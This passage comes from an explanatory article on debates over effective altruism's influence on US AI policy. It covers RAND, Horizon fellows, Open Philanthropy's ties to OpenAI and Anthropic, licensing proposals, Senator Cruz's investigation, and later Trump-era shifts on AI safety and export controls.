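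The Washington Examiner lists the White House and the Commerce Department among Horizon's placements, but gives no dates and doesn't link either to the drafting. One fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, researched how those controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. His subject is close to that of section 4 of the order, and this is the closest the published evidence comes to connecting Horizon with the drafting. Cruz's letter to RAND mentions Horizon only in connection with its funder, its placements and Matheny's seat on its board. Shared funding and staff are not evidence that Horizon contributed to the text.

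CSET's Ben Buchanan had moved to the White House, but the Washington Examiner's article on his hiring does not discuss who drafted the order.

### The planned award from NIST

RAND could also have gained influence by helping agencies carry out the order after it was signed. In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to do the department's share of that work, which included research on how to test AI models.

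In mid-December, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST, criticising it for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for planned research grants connected with the institute. VentureBeat, relying on Politico's reporting, said their concern centred on a possible grant to RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that NIST would not say who was to receive the awards.

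The committee members had a stronger procedural case than Cruz, and it did not depend on who had written the order. An agency that awards research money without open competition invites suspicion of favouritism, especially if the recipient has advised on the policy behind the research. But the sums were small. Early in 2024 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million to establish the whole institute, less than Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023.

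### Revocation, and what survived it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended Biden's instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not automatically cancel everything agencies had already done under the order. In a further order that month, Trump therefore told his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old one, and the White House to revise and reissue the rules on agencies' own use of AI (Federal Register, 2025). The administration justified the change by calling Biden's requirements for companies "unnecessarily burdensome", Fortune reported.

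In 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission with more emphasis on competition with China, according to a press report on Longterm Wiki. CAISI was still working with the leading AI companies in June 2026, when a letter from Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, placed it at the centre of federal work on evaluating AI (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

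By then Trump had moved partway back to his predecessor's policy. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described the shift in May as a "head-spinning policy pirouette". Early in June, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, welcomed his new executive order on advanced AI. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, its AI director, Mahmood (2026), said the order would let national security agencies test the most powerful models if companies agreed. Biden, by contrast, had required companies to report the results of their own tests.

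## What was the dispute over effective altruism's influence about?

The public argument began on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation of Open Philanthropy's money in Washington. Critics complained that Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon, had ties to the AI companies Congress was about to regulate, and that the fellowship favoured people who shared its funder's worries about AI. They also thought those worries drew attention away from harm AI was already doing and would lead to rules that protected the largest companies. The AI researchers among these critics wanted Congress to regulate AI, but within a year Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed Biden's AI rules, cited the same article.

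### What Politico found

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at two congressional committees and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. He asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

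| Office | Fellow's subject | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Senior aides supervise the fellow, and the senator decides policy |
| Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | "Limited involvement" in AI policy; mainly helps with Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan |
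| House Science Committee | AI | Works under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee has since hired the fellow |

Bordelon concluded that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His main evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among the things fellows would do, and photographs of Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows inside the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum that September. This is good evidence that fellows had access, but he identified no passage of a bill that a fellow had written, no senator who had changed position on a fellow's advice, and no instruction to a fellow from Horizon or Open Philanthropy.

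### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later ran it, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and by 2023 OpenAI and Asana shared a board member.

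The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the fellowship in 2021, was one of Anthropic's four directors by October 2023. Anthropic later hired Karnofsky.

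Tim Stretton, who directs work on Congress at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests or draft bills that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to secrecy. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide the source of the money, and asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy advisers through a seemingly independent foundation.

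Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". In The Chronicle of Philanthropy he added that people who have worked at big AI companies can be quite critical of those companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the OpenAI grant had bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to suspect anyone of acting for money. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

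Stretton went too far when he called the fellows the AI industry's own staffers, because no evidence shows an AI company choosing or paying them. Levine's answer is also incomplete. A conflict of interest exists when someone's interests could be at odds with their duties, whatever their motives, and Moskovitz owned part of a company that Congress might regulate. Skaggs's demand for disclosure was the easiest to meet. Senate supervisors must already report who pays a fellow, but in these cases they would name Horizon, not its donors.

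In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He no longer stands to profit personally from those shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value gives his charity more to spend on grants, including grants for AI policy.

Gifts from Anthropic employees may soon tie Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, more closely to the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as the biggest funder among the organisations that could receive those gifts. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicted that it would be one of two main channels for the new AI fortunes.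 If that happens, Stretton's objection will apply with more force than in 2023, when the grantmaker was funded mostly by Facebook wealth.

### Selection for shared priorities

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both deny screening applicants for belief in AI risk. According to the August 2022 document that Politico found, shared concerns were welcome but not required. The programme's recruitment posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, are stronger evidence.

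In 2021 Open Philanthropy listed its selection criteria for the programme's first cohort. Apart from seniority, the first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Applicants also had to write a statement on how their plans fitted its goals. When a reader asked how the programme differed from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships, the organisers answered that the training and placements would be much the same, but that when selecting fellows they were "particularly excited" about people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

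In its call for the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for "sufficient alignment" with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Applications closed in September 2022 for placements beginning in 2023, so the fellows whom Politico found in Senate offices in autumn 2023 had probably applied under this call. None of the first-cohort hosts named in the call was a congressional office.

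Zwetsloot's denial may be accurate for Horizon's later rounds, but it doesn't fit the published criteria for the people Politico was asking about. Those criteria left room for disagreement. Someone can think pandemics and AI deserve more attention without expecting either to end humanity, and both calls asked for people who could work with colleagues they disagreed with. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source was anonymous and friendly to the institute, but the essays at least show that not all fellows agree with the funder.

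### Attention to present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would lead Congress to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She wanted Congress to deal with what AI systems already do, such as reproducing bias, spreading misinformation, and weakening copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He asked how likely they were and what the estimates were based on.

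RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. This is true of a research organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress. He thought lawmakers would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so a bill about distant dangers could use up the only chance to pass a bill about discrimination.

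To show that this happened, a critic would need to find a measure on present harms that lawmakers set aside for one on catastrophic risk. Neither researcher named one to Politico. Raji had attended the Senate's September forum, and that month civil society groups, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. The researchers' side also had access to lawmakers, though it had less money and, as Raji complained, less coordination. Biden's executive order, signed seventeen days after the article appeared, dealt with both kinds of risk, but it does not settle the argument about Congress, since a president can act on many subjects at once.

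Some Horizon fellows also worked on more immediate problems. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, and that others' subjects included checking AI tools for equity. He chose these examples himself, so they don't show how common such work was.

### Whom would licences burden?

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who later testified to the Senate, emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. It would require companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, and he hoped this would "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients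 to keep it and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was unfinished.

RAND received its first gift for this work from Open Philanthropy in the same month. Alstott had written the proposal and sent it around Congress by the 19th, so the gift is unlikely to have bought his opinion. Open Philanthropy more probably supported people who already agreed with it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because people outside the circle who might have objected could not weigh the proposal as staffers could. It also fits Venkatasubramanian's complaint that the network's work was "all kind of hidden".

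Raji argued that a licensing rule would entrench the few companies able to meet its conditions. Levine argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems, who would be exempt.

Levine and Raji were describing different competitors. As Levine said, a start-up that builds small models, below the threshold for a licence, pays nothing while its larger rivals pay for one. Raji's point holds for a start-up that wants to train a model as powerful as OpenAI's, because it needs the same licence and has far less money for lawyers, security and testing. How many firms fall into each group depends on the threshold. If it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross it.

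The AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, which encouraged the suspicion that it would suit OpenAI. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", an objection close to Raji's. Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, but some of the experts he helped to fund were promoting the policy Clark had publicly rejected, which counts against the theory that they were working for Moskovitz's profit.

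### How opponents of regulation took up the story

Within days of the publication of Politico's report, other outlets began to change its emphasis. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Lazzaro presented the fellowships mainly as a case of tech companies influencing officials from the inside, alongside figures on what Amazon, Apple and Google spend on lobbying. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the report as a story about a "left-wing" billionaire's network.

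Cruz brought the dispute into the Senate on 1 July 2024, when he wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF). He sent similar letters to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Agencies claimed to have finished every action due within 180 days under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and Cruz suspected that they had filled the gap with outsiders on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In the NSF letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked for the name, office, duties and written agreement of each person on loan, and gave the agency until 15 July to reply.

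His best point was about record-keeping. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the law. Without such records, people outside an agency cannot easily check who pays its borrowed staff.

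The rest of the case was weaker. Cruz wrote that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from within, and his press release was titled *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. But the funders he named were two rich individuals, Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. He relied on a New York Post article for his claims about Moskovitz's fellows. He also named two officials who had once worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but didn't connect either to Horizon. He described the law as a way to get staff "at no cost", although by his own account NSF had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 such positions. That is many times the number of fellows Horizon has ever placed.

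None of the four agencies is publicly known to have replied. The Washington Examiner mentioned the letters in April 2026 but did not report a reply, and Cruz's office did not respond to its questions.

Cruz also used Politico's article against some of the people quoted in it. He cited it for the charge that fellows served their funders, then attacked the White House science office's work on "algorithmic discrimination", which he called an alarmist phrase meant to justify censorship. Venkatasubramanian had feared that Congress would neglect that same work.

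### Other fellowships, and the shortage of staff

Horizon's defenders pointed out that outside groups have long paid for people to work in government in Washington. The AAAS places fellows in both Congress and the executive branch, and the founders of Horizon's programme modelled theirs partly on it. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. It had placed 130 by December 2025, more than Horizon, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

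TechCongress and Horizon differ in funding and selection. TechCongress says that no donor provides more than 20 percent of its budget, and that it takes no corporate money and avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas. Horizon also refuses corporate money, but at least 41 percent of its income from 2022 to 2024 came from Moskovitz and Tuna, about twice the share that TechCongress allows a single donor. The early fellowship also asked applicants to share its funder's priorities. TechCongress would have avoided some of the people Open Philanthropy most wanted to recruit. The comparison shows that outside pay is normal, which Stretton had not denied, but it does not answer his objection to a funder with its own policy interests.

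Schmidt's arrangements are a closer parallel, and Venkatasubramanian called the two "the same playbook". In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarised Politico's finding that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office, among others. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. In 2023, Schmidt's commercial interests were broader than Moskovitz's and included AI companies and a defence contractor. His policy aims were also nearly opposite to Moskovitz's, since he wanted faster AI development to compete with China, and a group he funded dismissed protective regulation as "virtue signaling".

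Supporters and critics agreed in 2023 that too few people in Congress understood technology, and this was still true three years later. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. In other offices, aides cover AI along with other subjects. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them.

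Irwin's report supports Horizon's claim that its fellows fill a gap, at least in the House. It also weakens a common reassurance, stressed by Heinrich's spokesperson, that senior aides supervise the fellow. Aides who know little about AI are poorly placed to notice a one-sided briefing, so an office with no other source of AI expertise benefits most from a fellow but is also least able to check the fellow's advice.

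Fellowships have not closed the gap either. By the end of 2025, 30 of TechCongress's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, and five more were about to. Zwetsloot accepts this limitation and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs this capacity permanently and in-house.

### Export controls and the Trump administration

In 2025 the argument moved to the sale of advanced chips to China. That August, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most powerful chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. During the fellowship, Banks's office had worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked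 whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act, and Banks's office did not respond.

The newspaper also found that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited her with work "supporting export controls". This is more specific than anything in Politico's report because it connects a fellow to one side of a policy question. Horizon replied that it takes no positions and that host organisations direct all of a fellow's work. Many Republicans who worry about China favour such controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks might well have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The overlap shows shared views and perhaps some help from a fellow.

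By then members of the administration were attacking the movement by name. In October 2025, during a public quarrel between the White House and Anthropic, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry at losing influence (Fortune, 2025). The attacks grew sharper in September 2026, when the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted this as an attempt by opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to new laws.

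Like Venkatasubramanian in 2023, these officials dismissed warnings of catastrophe, but he had wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems already in use, while they were defending an administration that wanted as little regulation as possible. They were no longer talking about who pays a senator's adviser. Their campaign had not calmed the public by the time Forlini wrote, when a recent Politico poll had found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.
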